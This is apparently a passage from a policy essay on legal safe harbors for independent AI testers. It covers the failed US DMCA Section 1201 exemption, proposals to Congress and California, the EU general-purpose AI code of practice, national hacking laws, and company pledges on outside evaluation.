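The most direct attempt to protect uninvited testers through US law began in 2023. Jonathan Weiss, an individual petitioner, asked for research on bias in generative AI to be exempted from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing access controls. Supporters argued that the exemption should cover research on AI trustworthiness more broadly. The Librarian of Congress grants such exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office.

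*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) lists Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section among the supporters of the request for an exemption. The section advises federal prosecutors on hacking cases, so it would have had good reason to object if it thought the exemption would shelter criminals.

The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed its advice. Supporters of an exemption must show that Section 1201 itself prevents, or is likely to prevent, lawful uses of copyrighted works. The Office concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms. A company that dislikes a test can close the tester's account whether or not Section 1201 applies, so an exemption wouldn't have solved the problem. The Office accepted that the research was important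 and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

This reasoning is persuasive about accounts, and it also gives testers a useful argument. If Section 1201 isn't the real obstacle to their work, a company may find it harder to convince a court that an ordinary jailbreak violates the section. But a court could disagree, and an exemption would have removed that doubt. The next exemptions are due in October 2027, so a new request couldn't help anyone before then.

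### Two recommendations to legislators

Klyman and colleagues took their case to Congress before the copyright decision, making two main requests in a June 2024 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists.

The first concerned bounties, which Congress had already told the Department of Defense to pay to people who found security holes in the AI models it was adopting. The memo included draft wording to extend these bounties to "unsafe model behaviors". This would have created an official way to be paid for reporting some of the problems that companies' own bounties exclude, though only in models that the department used.

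The second request was for a legal safe harbor. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act contained one for research on social media, but it probably left out generative AI. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to include AI platforms and to make their owners share information with researchers.

The memo also reports that several companies said they wouldn't change their policies until the government forced them to. It doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check this. What it reports is plausible, though, since a company's lawyers have little reason to give up a legal claim voluntarily. The memo's assertion that safety testing adds no safety risks is less convincing, because someone could pose as a researcher to get dangerous information.

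A year later, California received similar advice. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for guidance. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended a safe harbor for independent evaluators like the protections for people who test computer security. Percy Liang, who helped organize the 2024 open letter, co-wrote the report, so its advice wasn't entirely independent of the earlier campaign. It still carried more official weight than an open letter because the governor had asked for it.

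California's legislators followed other parts of the report. Their 2025 law on frontier AI requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns, for example by reporting a dangerous model to the authorities, but not outside researchers with the same evidence. The two California laws of 2026 added rules for auditors but no safe harbor. No legislature appears to have adopted what either the California report or the Federation of American Scientists' memo recommended for outside researchers.

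### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has come closest to the 2024 proposal. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models in addition to their own testing, with exceptions if, for example, they can't find anyone suitable. Once a model is on the market, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning, where these exist. Testing the version with the fewest safeguards can show whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that its safeguards normally block.

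Developers also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In effect, the code combines the two safe harbors proposed in 2024. Evaluators keep this protection as long as they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure policy, but the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days, compared with 90 days in the 2024 proposal.

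The protection is seriously limited because the code lets developers choose which evaluators get this access. Developers must publish their selection criteria, which makes it harder to reject critics without explanation. But Reid Southen, who tested Midjourney on his own initiative, would have been protected only if the company had first accepted his application. The code's safety chapter also focuses on large-scale dangers such as weapons and loss of control, so it probably would not have covered his evidence of copied film scenes.

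Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, regulators rather than companies choose which researchers get data from the largest online platforms. Researchers can apply to a national regulator, and must show that their request is necessary for the research and proportionate to its purpose. The platform can object and propose other data, but the regulator decides. Lawmakers could have regulators choose AI testers in the same way, although people would still need some protection for tests that are too small or urgent for an application.

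### Computer misuse laws

Some countries have changed their hacking laws to protect researchers, but the changes mainly cover computer security research. Since 2023, Belgium has let people look for security holes in a system without the owner's permission if they mean no harm and promptly report what they find. Portugal added a similar protection in December 2025.

These laws could help someone who finds a way to make an AI agent leak private emails, because that is much like an ordinary security hole. They are less likely to help someone who gets a chatbot to produce hate speech, because that doesn't expose a weakness in the company's computer security. The US Justice Department's 2022 charging policy has the same gap.

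The new defence in England and Wales will cover AI testing only for illegal sexual images and only by organizations the government has authorized. Such strict control would be much harder to justify for tests of medical advice.

### From the 2023 pledge to the 2026 accord

Companies show the same preference for chosen evaluators in their official pledges. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The promise covered anyone who found a flaw, including unsafe behavior. Companies could keep it by offering bounties or prizes, or by adding their AI systems to their existing bounties for security holes.

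The last option was the easiest, and it let companies claim to have kept the pledge while ignoring most flaws in their models' answers. Klyman and colleagues found that by mid-2024 some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research or offered researchers concrete protection. Companies have since opened more reporting channels, including OpenAI's 2026 bounty for safety problems. But OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to encourage outsiders.

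The 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is easier to keep because a company can satisfy it by signing contracts with a few organizations. It also suits governments, because officials can oversee five licensed verifiers more easily than thousands of individual chatbot users.

The law has therefore adopted the part of the norm that concerns official evaluation, but has left the protection of uninvited testers mostly to the companies. Legislators who wanted to protect these testers could turn the European code's promise not to retaliate into a legal duty and extend it to anyone who meets the conditions, whether or not the developer has selected them.
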